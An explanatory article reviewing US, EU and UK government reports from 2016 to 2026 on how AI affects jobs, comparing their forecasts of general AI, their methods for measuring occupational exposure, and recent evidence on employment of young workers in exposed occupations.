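# Government reports on AI and jobs, from the 2016 Obama White House report to 2026

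## Who wrote the reports and how much AI progress they assumed

The Executive Office of the President, under Barack Obama, released *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* on December 20, 2016. The report is about how artificial intelligence (AI) would change American jobs and pay, and what government should do about it. Staff from five offices wrote it: the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), the Domestic Policy Council, the National Economic Council, the Office of Management and Budget, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Jason Furman, one of the five officials who signed it, then chaired the CEA, a small group of economists who advise the president.

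Two months before the jobs report, the administration published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a broader survey that covered regulation, research funding, safety and weapons. The administration promised to follow it with a closer study of jobs. When the jobs report came out, Donald Trump had won the presidential election and was a month from taking office. The report therefore described the economic effects of AI as a challenge for "the next Administration and its successors."

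Their central claim was that technology alone does not determine who gains from it. They pointed out that other rich countries had seen much the same technological change as the United States over the previous four decades. Yet American income inequality had risen further, and the share of prime-age American men working or looking for work had fallen more steeply than almost anywhere else. They looked to policies and institutions, such as schooling, collective bargaining and minimum wages, to explain the difference. The comparison gives good reason to doubt that machines alone drive inequality, but it is a weaker guide to AI because the earlier technologies all left most people with work that machines could not do.

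Several governments have since written similar reports. The CEA and the European Commission wrote *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Future of Workforces* after American and European officials agreed on a joint study at a trade and technology meeting in September 2021. It came out in December 2022 with a disclaimer on the title page that its views do not necessarily represent the positions of the United States, the European Union or EU member states. In 2024, under President Biden, the CEA included a chapter on AI in its annual Economic Report of the President, then published a separate paper on AI and the labor market. Under President Trump, it issued *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* in January 2026 and returned to the subject in April.

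In Britain, the consultancy PwC wrote a study of AI and employment for the business ministry in 2021, and the Department for Education published an analysis of jobs exposed to AI in 2023. The Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026, with "This is not a statement of policy" printed at the top.

### Exposed, displaced, gross and net

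Headlines about these reports disagree in large part because they count different things. The 2016 White House report uses school-bus drivers as an example because the job combines driving with looking after children. A made-up school district shows how the terms differ.

Suppose the district employs ten drivers when self-driving buses come on the market. All ten jobs have high *exposure*, which means that AI could in principle perform or assist many of their tasks. High exposure does not mean that the district will buy the buses. Suppose it does, and it keeps seven drivers on board to mind the children and dismisses the other three. Those three have suffered *displacement*, which means that they lost their jobs because a machine now does the work. The seven who stay no longer have to drive, so they are free to look after the children. Economists use *complementarity* to mean how likely AI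 is to assist people in this way instead of replacing them.

The *gross* effect on jobs is a loss of three. If the district also hires two technicians to maintain the buses, the *net* effect is a loss of one. Ten, three and one are all correct figures for the same district. The CEA described its own 2016 count of threatened driving jobs as "not a net calculation."

### The forecast of 2016

Any measure of exposure to AI depends on an assumption about how capable AI will become. The White House stated its assumption in the cover letter to the December 2016 report. It expected machines to keep matching and exceeding human performance on more and more individual tasks, but thought it "unlikely" that they would show broadly applicable intelligence at or above the human level within 20 years, or by the end of 2036. The October cover letter has almost the same sentence, but with "very unlikely."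 The White House did not explain the softer wording in the December letter.

The National Science and Technology Council explained the basis for the forecast in the October report. It distinguished narrow AI, which handles one area such as translation or image recognition, from general AI, a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. (Later writers mostly call general AI artificial general intelligence, or AGI.) Decades of attempts to extend narrow AI into general AI had made little progress, and the council agreed with what it saw as the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It was also wary of the field's record of predictions. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

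The same document cites a survey of AI researchers that fits the forecast badly. Half of the respondents thought human-level general AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. To also consider it "very unlikely" by 2036, a typical respondent would have had to expect most of the chance to fall between 2036 and 2040. The council fairly called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, but that uncertainty also applied to its own date.

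The forecast shaped what the December report said about jobs. The report said that AI still could not replicate "social or general intelligence, creativity, or human judgment," and that robots remained clumsy. People whose work depended on those abilities, many of them well educated and well paid, therefore looked safer than other workers.

The Executive Office of the President discussed the alternative in a box titled "The End of Work?" It argued that earlier technologies took over particular human abilities: the wheel and the lever replaced or extended muscle, factory processes added speed, and computers took over calculation. None of them had intelligence, so people kept an advantage in work that required it. AI replicates intelligence itself, and as it improves, the set of skills at which people are better may shrink. The office therefore asked whether AI would help many workers at all,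 whereas economists usually ask whether a new technology will help more educated or less educated workers.

Income would then move from workers to owners of capital. It might also become concentrated among very few people, because markets for information technology tend to have only a few winners. This point comes from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, under the name "superstar-biased technological change." At the extreme, production would need so little human labor that wages could no longer be the main way of distributing what an economy produces, and society would have to find another.

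The box called this scenario speculative, gave no probability for it, and ended by noting that AI might create new products and jobs, as earlier technologies had. In standard economic theory, however, better machines need not end work. Even if machines are better at everything, people keep a comparative advantage (in the work where their disadvantage is smallest) as long as there are too few machines to do it all. Wages could still fall below what people can live on, which would be enough to support the box's conclusion about income.

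By 2026 prominent people were making the same case. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, quotes the economist Anton Korinek, who thinks labor could become "optional for the economy" if the pursuit of AGI succeeds. It also quotes the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, who describes mass unemployment from AI as a potential crisis. In its account of the debate, those who expect slower change think technical limits will slow AI progress, and that unreliable output and the difficulty of reorganizing firms will slow adoption. They mostly do not dispute what AGI would do to work.

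### Leaving AGI out, or planning for five futures

Most government economists have dealt with this uncertainty by narrowing the subject. In a 2022 study published five days after ChatGPT came out, the White House and the European Commission noted that machines surpassing human intelligence would have an "extraordinary" impact, but that artificial general intelligence was "not a focal aspect" of their work. They illustrated the state of the art with a paragraph written by OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and mentioned concerns that there might soon be another slump in AI research.

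The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) draws the same distinction more formally. It defines AGI as a hypothetical AI that can perform all the intellectual tasks that people can, and places its implications "generally outside the scope" of the analysis. The council's reason is that its methods would not work for AGI, since nearly all the growth studies it surveys assume that AI can only partly replace human labor. Citing a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, the council notes that if AI could do every human task, capital would become a substitute for labor and the economy would grow by 45 percent a year.

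An economist who wants to work from measured data has good reason to leave AGI out. But the report's conclusions about workers then hold only if AGI does not arrive, and the council itself notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google are all trying to build AGI or something beyond it. The council also classifies current systems in a way that favors its assumption. It counts ChatGPT and today's AI agents (programs that carry out actions toward a goal) as "specialized" because they cannot do everything a person can. In 2016, narrow AI meant something much more limited, a collection of programs that each seemed to need its own methods.

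The UK Government Office for Science, working with the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry, described five scenarios for 2030 rather than making a single forecast. The scenarios update a set it developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It scored each one from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, including AI capability, adoption and labor displacement. Even the lowest capability score represents systems substantially better than those of 2026.

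| Scenario | AI capability by 2030 | Displacement score | What happens to jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | Automates many digital tasks, struggles with open-ended ones (1) | 1 | Losses stay within the most junior and routine roles, or firms only hire less |
| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn (1) | 3 | Technology, finance and professional firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers, who generally find new work, often at much lower pay |
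| Augmented Growth | Matches an average person at most cognitive tasks (3) | 2 | Some roles go and many new ones appear; unemployment stays stable and real wages grow faster |
| Transformation Economy | Same as Augmented Growth (3) | 4 | Unemployment reaches recession levels; only half of those replaced find new jobs |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (5) | 5 | Unemployment passes recession levels while the economy grows rapidly |

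AI is equally capable in the British office's Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, but their displacement scores differ by two points. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and most firms use AI to produce more. In Transformation Economy, most firms use it to automate whatever staff can do remotely. This is similar to the Obama White House's claim that technology alone does not decide the outcome, although the British office assumed the difference rather than finding it in data.

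The office left out any response by the UK government so that officials could test their own policies against each scenario. A ministry can use the scenarios to examine whether a retraining scheme would still work in Take-Off, but not to decide how much money to set aside for that possibility, because the office didn't say how likely each scenario was.

### The forecast ten years on

Half of the 20 years have passed. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council asked researchers which milestones would suggest that general AI was getting closer. Their answers included a robot as good as a person at the full range of housework, a single method for applications that then needed several, and a model that could apply what it had learned from translating English into Spanish to translating Chinese into French or writing poetry in Russian. Language models now translate and write poetry, and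 single systems handle text, images, audio and video. The housework milestone has not been reached, and even in the middle British scenarios, robots are not widespread outside industry in 2030.

Progress has been fastest in software. The Government Office for Science cites figures from the evaluation group METR showing that the length of programming task the best models can finish about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The office describes current systems as highly autonomous and better than experts in certain domains. In three of its five scenarios, AI matches or passes people at most cognitive work by 2030. In 2016 the White House thought this unlikely before 2036. That forecast could still prove right, but it is no longer a safe basis for a report on jobs. The narrower belief that AI could not do creative and judgment-based work failed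 much sooner. By 2022 the White House and the Commission were warning that AI could automate "nonroutine" tasks and expose large new parts of the workforce.

Furman's views changed over the same period. In July 2016 he said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. In *Policies for the future of work should be based on its past* (2024), he still wrote that work had "changed surprisingly little" in fifteen years of debate, apart from the shift to working from home. In October 2026 he told the news site Axios that if he ran the CEA again and had to choose between 20 staff economists and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" take the AI.

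*Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) collected objections from former colleagues. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the CEA under Biden, argued that White House economics depends on sensing how people are reacting, which AI does badly. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, asked where senior economists would come from if nobody hired junior ones. Casey Mulligan, who served on the CEA staff in Trump's first term, had built AI tools at two federal offices and reported that the offices then needed more economists, because faster research raised demand for it.

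On November 1, Furman (2026) repeated and expanded the claim in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimating that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did when he ran it. This is one man's estimate, and it covers only the work the council did then, so Mulligan's experience doesn't contradict it. AI may be able to do most of an office's old tasks while the office finds new ones and hires more people.

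Furman thinks the job of chair of the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) is different because of its tasks, not the talent it requires. A chair attends meetings, briefs the president, testifies to Congress and makes speeches. As a junior staffer under President Clinton, Furman tracked data, wrote memos and drafted reports, and he believes AI under senior direction could do 95 percent of that work. The White House's National Economic Council hires similar young economists, but they spend their time running meetings and building coalitions. Furman considers most of them safer from AI than even some senior CEA staff. He doubts that measures of exposure to AI will capture such differences.

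## How the reports estimate which jobs are exposed

Furman's doubts apply to a whole group of related estimates. In December 2016 the Executive Office of the President reported that researchers' estimates of the share of American jobs under threat over the next decade or two ranged from 9 to 47 percent. The gap mostly reflects different ways of counting jobs rather than different views of what machines can do, because the 9 percent estimate is based on the scores used to produce the 47 percent estimate.

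For scale, the office noted that shrinking and closing businesses cut about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, while other businesses usually add slightly more. It also warned that the economy adjusts less well when job losses come quickly or affect occupations that people find hard to leave.

### Forty-seven percent: rating whole occupations

The high figure comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013). Frey and Osborne used O*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes the tasks, skills and abilities in each occupation. They matched it to employment figures, which gave them 702 occupations covering about 97 percent of American jobs.

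Frey and Osborne read the task descriptions of 70 occupations with a group of machine learning researchers. They labeled an occupation 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They labeled only the occupations they were most sure about.

To extend these judgments to the rest, they needed a theory of what makes a job hard to automate. They proposed three bottlenecks that they expected to last another decade or two: perceiving and handling objects in cluttered surroundings, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They used nine O*NET ratings as proxies for these bottlenecks, including finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and persuasion. Most of the ratings measure the level of ability a job demands. For example, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level of manual dexterity, while open-heart surgery requires a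 high level.

A statistical model then learned from the 70 labels how the nine ratings relate to automation. It gives each occupation a hidden score *f*, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, and a score of about 0.85 gives 70 percent. The model, a Gaussian process classifier, assumes that occupations with similar ratings have similar scores. It can also represent cases where one rating matters only when another is high, which a simple linear model can't do.

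Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the labeled occupations and predicting the labels of the other half, and they repeated this 100 times. Given one occupation labeled automatable and one labeled not automatable, the model rated the first as more likely to be automatable about 89 percent of the time. This shows that the researchers labeled jobs consistently, but not that they were right about the technology.

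In the last step, they ran the model on all 702 occupations and classed those that scored above 70 percent as high risk. These accounted for 47 percent of employment, with 19 percent at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk. The high-risk group included most transport, office-support and factory workers, as well as cashiers and telemarketers. The paper gives no firm date for when these jobs could be automated, only "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two."

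### Nine percent: rating the tasks of individual workers

The method treats everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, argues that this exaggerates the danger. Bookkeeping clerks, for example, had an automation score of 98 percent, but only 24 percent of them do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople scored 92 percent, but only 4 percent of them work without either.

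Their alternative uses an international survey of adults, known as PIAAC, in which workers report what they do at work. The survey identifies American workers' occupations only in broad groups, so each worker matched several of Frey and Osborne's scores. The OECD researchers dealt with this by repeating two steps:

1. They estimated how the scores vary with a worker's tasks, education, income, employer size and other characteristics, and used the result to predict a score for each worker.
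2. They compared each worker's possible scores with the prediction, gave more weight to the closer ones, and estimated the relationship again.

Arntz and colleagues repeated the calculation until the weights stopped changing. This gave each worker an individual score, and 9 percent of American workers scored 70 percent or higher. When they applied the same relationship to other countries, the share ranged from 6 percent in South Korea to 12 percent in Austria.

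"The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries" attributes the fall in the share of jobs at high risk, from 47 to 9 percent, to the variety of tasks within occupations. That is surely part of the reason, but some of the fall probably comes from the statistical method. Suppose half of a group of workers start with scores of 90 percent and half with 10 percent. If the survey answers explain only some of the difference, the predictions might be 65 and 35. The average is still 50, but the share above the 70 percent threshold has dropped from half to zero. The actual predictions did bunch toward the middle. The 9 percent figure excludes a worker at 65 percent, so the other 91 percent of jobs are not necessarily safe from automation.

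The OECD figure relies on the 2013 labels, so it is not an independent assessment of AI. Both studies measured technical capability. Arntz and colleagues stressed that firms adopt machines slowly, that workers switch tasks, and that new technology creates jobs, so neither percentage is a forecast of displacement.

### The breakdown by wage

The White House economists used the Frey and Osborne scores to estimate which workers were at risk. According to the text of the December 2016 report, 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 31 percent of those paying $20 to $40 and 4 percent of those paying more. The report's chart has the same numbers and a title about shares of jobs, but its axis is labeled "Median Probability of Automation."

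The axis label is right, as the Council of Economic Advisers' *Technology and Innovation* (2016) shows. This chapter of that year's Economic Report of the President had published the same three numbers in February and explained the calculation. The council matched each occupation's score to its median wage, sorted the occupations into three wage bands and took the median score in each band, which gave 0.83, 0.31 and 0.04.

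The median score for occupations paying under $20 was 83 percent, so at least half of them were above the 70 percent line, but the share could be 55 percent or 80 percent. In the top band, a median of 4 percent means that most occupations were at low risk, not that 4 percent of the jobs were at high risk. On the day the chapter came out, the Washington Examiner (2016) reported "an 83 percent chance" that robots would take low-wage workers' jobs, treating a score for technical feasibility as a prediction.

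The general pattern held after the correction. Low-paid occupations scored far higher than well-paid ones, and the OECD researchers found a similar pattern by education. They estimated that 44 percent of American workers without a high school degree held highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree. In 2016 the White House therefore expected AI to continue skill-biased technical change, which raises demand for highly educated workers relative to others.

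### The driving-jobs estimate

The CEA made its own estimate for self-driving vehicles. It picked occupations that consist mostly of driving and gave each a range of "replacement weights," the shares of its jobs that the technology might threaten. It then multiplied the number of jobs in each occupation by these weights to get the totals.

| Occupation | Jobs, May 2015 | Weight | Jobs threatened, low | Jobs threatened, high |
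| --- | ---: | --- | ---: | ---: |
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,678,280 | 0.8–1.0 | 1,342,620 | 1,678,280 |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 826,510 | 0.2–0.6 | 165,300 | 495,910 |
| School and special-client bus drivers | 505,560 | 0.3–0.4 | 151,670 | 202,220 |
| Self-employed (ride-hailing) drivers | 364,000 | 0.9–1.0 | 327,600 | 364,000 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 180,960 | 0.6–1.0 | 108,580 | 180,960 |
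| Transit and intercity bus drivers | 168,620 | 0.6–1.0 | 101,170 | 168,620 |
| **Total** | **3,723,930** | | **2,196,940** | **3,089,990** |

(The original table rounds the low figure for self-employed drivers to 328,000, so its column adds up to slightly more than its total.)

The report's estimate of "2.2 to 3.1 million" jobs comes from this calculation and depends heavily on one occupation, heavy truck drivers, who make up 61 percent of the low total and 54 percent of the high one. Halving their low weight from 0.8 to 0.4 would reduce the low total by about 671,000 jobs, to 1.5 million. Halving the low weight for delivery drivers would reduce it by only about 83,000.

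The CEA said it set the weights using job descriptions, case studies, and surveys of existing and planned technology, but it did not show how it got from that evidence to a weight of 0.8 for heavy-truck drivers. It also noted that these drivers may have to unload their trucks. Someone who expects freight companies to keep a person on board to unload, or to deal with bad weather and breakdowns, could reasonably choose a much lower weight.

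The ride-hailing row is also unreliable, because the CEA extrapolated it from Uber's earlier growth and counted a person who drives a few hours a week as one job. The total includes jobs that the technology would "substantially" alter without eliminating, but it leaves out salespeople, inspectors and others who drive only part of the day, because the CEA expected self-driving cars to make them more productive.

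This estimate relies on guesswork, but it is the easiest one to check because readers can replace any weight they disagree with and redo the sum. They can't do that with the 47 percent estimate.

### Why AI reaches beyond routine work

By 2022 the White House and the European Commission had a different account of which work was vulnerable. Economists had long divided tasks into routine ones, which follow explicit rules, and nonroutine ones. A programmer can write down the rules for sorting payroll records, but nobody can fully write down how to diagnose a patient or manage a team, because people know more than they can put into words (Polanyi's paradox). Routine tasks were most common in middle-paid jobs such as office clerk and machine operator, so computers reduced demand for these jobs relative to higher- and lower-paid ones.

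Machine learning avoids the paradox by learning from examples, so nobody has to state the rules. It could therefore automate nonroutine tasks in both low-paid and high-paid jobs. The two governments did not claim to know which group would be hurt more. If AI mainly automated the nonroutine work of low-paid people, high-paid employment would grow relatively faster, but the reverse could just as easily happen.

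The reports' best evidence came from a 2020 study by the economist Michael Webb, who compared job descriptions with patents. Webb's program extracts verb-noun pairs from job tasks, such as "diagnose condition," and counts how often similar pairs appear in patents for a given technology. By this measure, middle-wage workers were most exposed to software, and men under 30 and people without a high school education were most exposed to robots. For AI, the most exposed jobs included clinical laboratory technicians, chemical engineers and optometrists, and exposure was highest among educated and older workers. Patents show what inventors are working on, but an invention may never become a product that an employer would buy.

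The study included two case studies, on hiring and on warehousing. For hiring, CEA staff conducted six interviews in the summer of 2022 with four firms, an industry group and a scholar. They found that employers used AI at nearly every stage, to help write job advertisements, match résumés to openings, answer applicants' questions and run screening tests, often before a human recruiter took part. People still handled final interviews and persuaded candidates to accept offers. Personnel departments might need fewer staff, but they had also acquired new tasks, such as setting daily budgets for promoting job listings online. The study could not determine which effect was larger, and six interviews, some of them with companies that sell hiring tools, were unlikely to settle the question.

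Much of the warehousing case is about algorithmic management, in which software collects data on workers and directs what they do. The study's fullest example is taxi apps, where a driver may have 15 seconds to accept a trip without knowing the fare or destination. The driver keeps the job but has less control over it. Estimates of how many jobs AI could replace don't measure this kind of exposure.

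### The second test of 2024

Being exposed, then, can mean that AI replaces a worker, assists one or supervises one. In 2024 the CEA tried to separate replacement from assistance. It started with 41 work activities that O*NET rates for every occupation and, following a 2023 study by Rakesh Kochhar for the Pew Research Center, classed 16 of them as highly exposed to AI. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the formula in words:

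exposure = average importance of the 16 exposed activities − average importance of the other 25

The council measured each activity's importance to a job in standard deviations from the average occupation, then subtracted the figure for the job's other activities from the figure for its exposed ones. If a job's exposed activities are 0.6 above average and its other activities are 0.3 below, it scores 0.9. A job in which all 41 activities are 0.6 above average scores zero, even though AI might be able to do much of it. The index therefore ranks jobs by their mix of activities. Scores would not rise as AI improved unless the council added to its list of 16 exposed activities.

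The council's second test uses a different O*NET question, which asks how difficult or complex each activity has to be in a given job. The council averaged the answers over the 16 exposed activities and called the result "AI-related job performance requirements." It reasoned that difficult work costs more to automate fully, so employers will tend to use AI to assist the people who do it, and that replacement is more likely where the requirements are low. The 2024 Economic Report of the President estimated that 20 percent of workers were in highly exposed occupations, and that 10 percent were in highly exposed occupations with low requirements.

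In its July follow-up, the council called this second group "potentially AI-vulnerable" and reported some employment trends that fit the label. The council acknowledged that its measures correlate substantially with older measures of how computers affected jobs, which makes it hard to tell AI's effects from those of earlier technology.

Neither test estimates when AI will affect jobs. The Council of Economic Advisers' *An Economic Framework for Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the AI chapter of the same Economic Report, compares how quickly microwaves and flush toilets spread. More than 90 percent of American households had a microwave within 30 years of its invention, but toilets took over a century because homes first needed running water. Obstacles can also slow firms' adoption of AI. Firms may lack usable data, worry about liability for wrong predictions, or find that staff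 rely on the system too much. Banks adopted AI early to detect credit card fraud because they already had the data and could easily measure what a mistake cost.

### The British estimates

PwC's 2021 study for the UK business ministry estimated that about 7 percent of British jobs faced a high probability of automation (again, over 70 percent) within 5 years, 18 percent within 10 years and just under 30 percent within 20. These are gross figures, and PwC thought the long-run net effect on employment would be broadly neutral. Arntz and colleagues had estimated roughly 10 percent for the UK, 1.3 percentage points above the United States, but gave no firm date. The choice of period matters, since PwC's 20-year estimate is about four times its 5-year estimate.

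In November 2023 the Department for Education used a different kind of measure, adapted from an American index. The index links ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and language modeling, to 52 human abilities, and then to the occupations that need those abilities. Management consultants, financial managers, accountants and psychologists were among the most exposed, and roofers and plasterers among the least. In a separate ranking of exposure to large language models, telephone salespeople and solicitors were near the top. The department did not try to determine whether AI would replace these workers or help them.

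### Why professionals moved up the list

In seven years, the typical worker considered at risk changed from a cashier or truck driver to an accountant. Some of that change reflects differences in the technology. Webb's results are the best evidence of this, because the same method identified a different group of workers for each of software, robots and AI. The 2013 scores were also based on the assumption that machines would not soon be capable of originality or persuasion, which gave many professionals low risk scores. Language models have since weakened that assumption.

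The measures also changed. Frey and Osborne considered all computer-controlled equipment, including mobile robots, so their list had a lot of manual work on it. Most later studies looked at AI alone. Frey and Osborne's label of 1 also meant that machines could do *all* of a job, whereas accountants can rank high on the British index because AI could help with many parts of their work. Professionals now rank as more exposed than cashiers, but this doesn't mean they are more likely to be dismissed.

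Nobody has calculated how much of the shift comes from each cause, but the CEA's 2024 work shows that the choice of measure alone can change the result substantially. With the same technology and the same 16 activities, adding the question about difficulty halved the group of concern and removed the people with the most demanding work. This step assumes that difficult work is harder for AI to take over. That assumption was reasonable in 2024, but it is much less secure in programming now that the best models can complete some tasks that take a person many hours.

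## Whether exposed jobs are disappearing

High exposure need not mean fewer jobs. One reason is that AI may also create work, and in December 2016 the White House listed four kinds it expected. Some people would work alongside AI systems, as doctors might when diagnosing patients. Others would develop the systems, supervise and repair them, or help society adapt to them, such as by redesigning streets for self-driving cars. The White House did not estimate how many such jobs there would be, so the forecast is hard to check.

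In January 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers argued more generally that AI could increase the demand for labor. The economist William Stanley Jevons had observed in 1865 that more efficient engines increased the demand for coal, because people found new uses for the cheaper power. The council thinks the same could happen to labor only if AI makes workers much more productive, the savings reach customers as lower prices, and customers buy so much more that the extra work outweighs the time saved.

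Suppose 100 accountants prepare 1,000 tax returns a week at $200 each. AI then lets each accountant prepare 20 a week instead of 10, and the firm cuts its price by 40 percent, to $120. If orders rise to 1,500 a week, the firm needs only 75 accountants. Orders have to double to 2,000 to keep all 100 employed, and at 2,500 the firm needs 125.

Most of the council's examples concern resources such as water, electric light and road space. Its one example of a job is radiologists, whose employment is at a historic high although people once predicted that AI would replace them. The council also cites farming, which employed 43 percent of American workers in 1860 and 1.2 percent in 2015. Farms became far more productive, but demand for food did not grow enough to keep all those workers in farming. Workers moved into new occupations, which supports the council's optimism about total employment but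 not about any particular exposed job.

The council acknowledges that AI could break with the past if it comes to work as independently as people do, or if it raises productivity without creating new demand for labor. It does not discuss how close today's AI agents are to working that independently. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, the AI chapter of the White House's April 2026 Economic Report of the President, repeats the argument almost word for word. It adds no new evidence on jobs, and its latest unemployment figure is still 4.4 percent, from December 2025.

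The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market*, published on January 28, 2026, puts more weight on complementarity. It uses International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that 35 percent of British workers are in exposed jobs with high complementarity and 32 percent in exposed jobs with low complementarity. The American figures are 30 percent each. The IMF judges complementarity by the setting of a job, including how much responsibility it carries for other people and how serious a mistake would be. For instance, a country might insist on human judges even if AI could write sound rulings.

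The 32 percent are the workers AI is more likely to replace if it can do their tasks. But the rating depends partly on what societies will permit, which can change. The British government warns that researchers have done little to check such indices against real outcomes.

### Fewer advertisements and fewer young workers

Some of the evidence in the British assessment comes from job advertisements. A King's College London study by Klein Teeselink found that postings fell by 3.9 percent for each standard deviation of exposure, roughly the gap between an average occupation and one more exposed than five-sixths of the others. The fall was in well-paid occupations and became statistically significant about seven months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But postings returned to their original level after about 20 months. That recovery would be surprising if AI were steadily replacing people,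 since the models had improved a lot by then.

The consultancy McKinsey found that between 2022 and 2025 British job advertisements fell by 38 percent for occupations highly exposed to AI and by 21 percent for less exposed ones. On this comparison, AI could account for at most 17 of the 38 percentage points. The number of 16- to 24-year-olds working in computer programming fell more sharply, by 44 percent in 2024. But hospitality, where exposure to AI is low, accounted for 53 percent of British job losses between October 2024 and August 2025.

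The 2025 version of a Stanford University study found that employment among early-career workers in highly exposed occupations in the United States fell 13 percent relative to less exposed workers, after adjusting for conditions at each firm. The UK government cites the study but presents the result as an outright fall in employment.

Two other studies in the assessment found no effect. The Budget Lab at Yale University examined how the mix of American occupations changed over the 33 months after ChatGPT came out. Its researchers reasoned in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of workers in highly exposed jobs should have shrunk. It held steady. According to the British summary, the mix is not changing faster than in earlier technological transitions. But the Yale researchers, quoted in Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented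 US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025), wrote that the mix was changing faster than in the past, though not by much, and that the change began before AI was in wide use.

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys about AI use at work to official records of pay and hours. They found no measurable effect on either, even among people who used AI every day. Workplaces that adopted AI created and cut jobs at the same rate as other workplaces.

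### Exposure is not adoption

The UK government attaches two warnings to the studies that did find an effect. The first is that a job can be exposed to AI even if the employer hasn't adopted it. Only about one in five British firms used AI or planned to, and at those that used it, fewer than a third of employees did. In the United States, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) estimated that about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed American executives for two regional Federal Reserve banks, called adoption "widespread but shallow." The executives reported small net effects on employment in the near term, with larger cuts at larger firms.

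A study that sorts occupations by exposure may therefore find a gap between two groups of employers that mostly do not use AI. The Danish researchers avoided this problem by observing who used AI. Their approach has a different weakness, because firms that choose to adopt AI may differ in other ways from those that do not.

The British government also warns that exposed sectors are sensitive to interest rates. American rates began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and the Yale researchers argue that this hit information, finance and professional services especially hard. Those sectors are also highly exposed to AI, so a bank that stopped hiring junior analysts in 2023 could have been reacting to either higher rates or AI.

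### The Stanford gap reaches 19 percent

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an August 2026 update of the Stanford study, found that the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers was still widening in mid-2026. If interest rates were the whole explanation, the gap should have stopped growing some time after rates peaked. The data come from ADP, a payroll company that serves roughly one in six American workers (Fortune, 2026). The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data throughout.

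The Stanford economists sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to language models. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three, a decline of about 19 percent in the exposed occupations relative to the rest. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19 percent is not comparable with the 13 percent that the British government cited, which was calculated by an older method. By the new method, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and grew by four points over the next eleven months. Unlike the old method, the new one does not adjust for conditions at each firm, so a company that cuts staff of every kind can count as evidence about AI. In a summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists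 acknowledge that the firm-adjusted estimates still point the same way but now depend more on how the calculation is set up.

They also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and tested whether other differences between the two groups could explain the gap among young workers.

| What the comparison holds constant | Gap in employment growth, percentage points |
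| --- | ---: |
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Controlling for interest rates barely changes the gap, but controlling for education halves it, and the last figure is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The market for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be good at what colleges teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect the economists are trying to measure. They found a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree, which suggests that education is not the whole explanation. But exposed and less exposed occupations were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic.

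The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers also became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, by at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Few of those affected have been displaced in the strict sense, because most were never hired.

The result that points most directly to AI comes from data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic classifies requests by whether the user hands over a task or gets help with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment growth among the youngest workers was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of handed-over tasks. They found no such pattern for requests for help, which were associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. Interest rates would not obviously produce that difference. But the data cover only one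 company's product, and the economists do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

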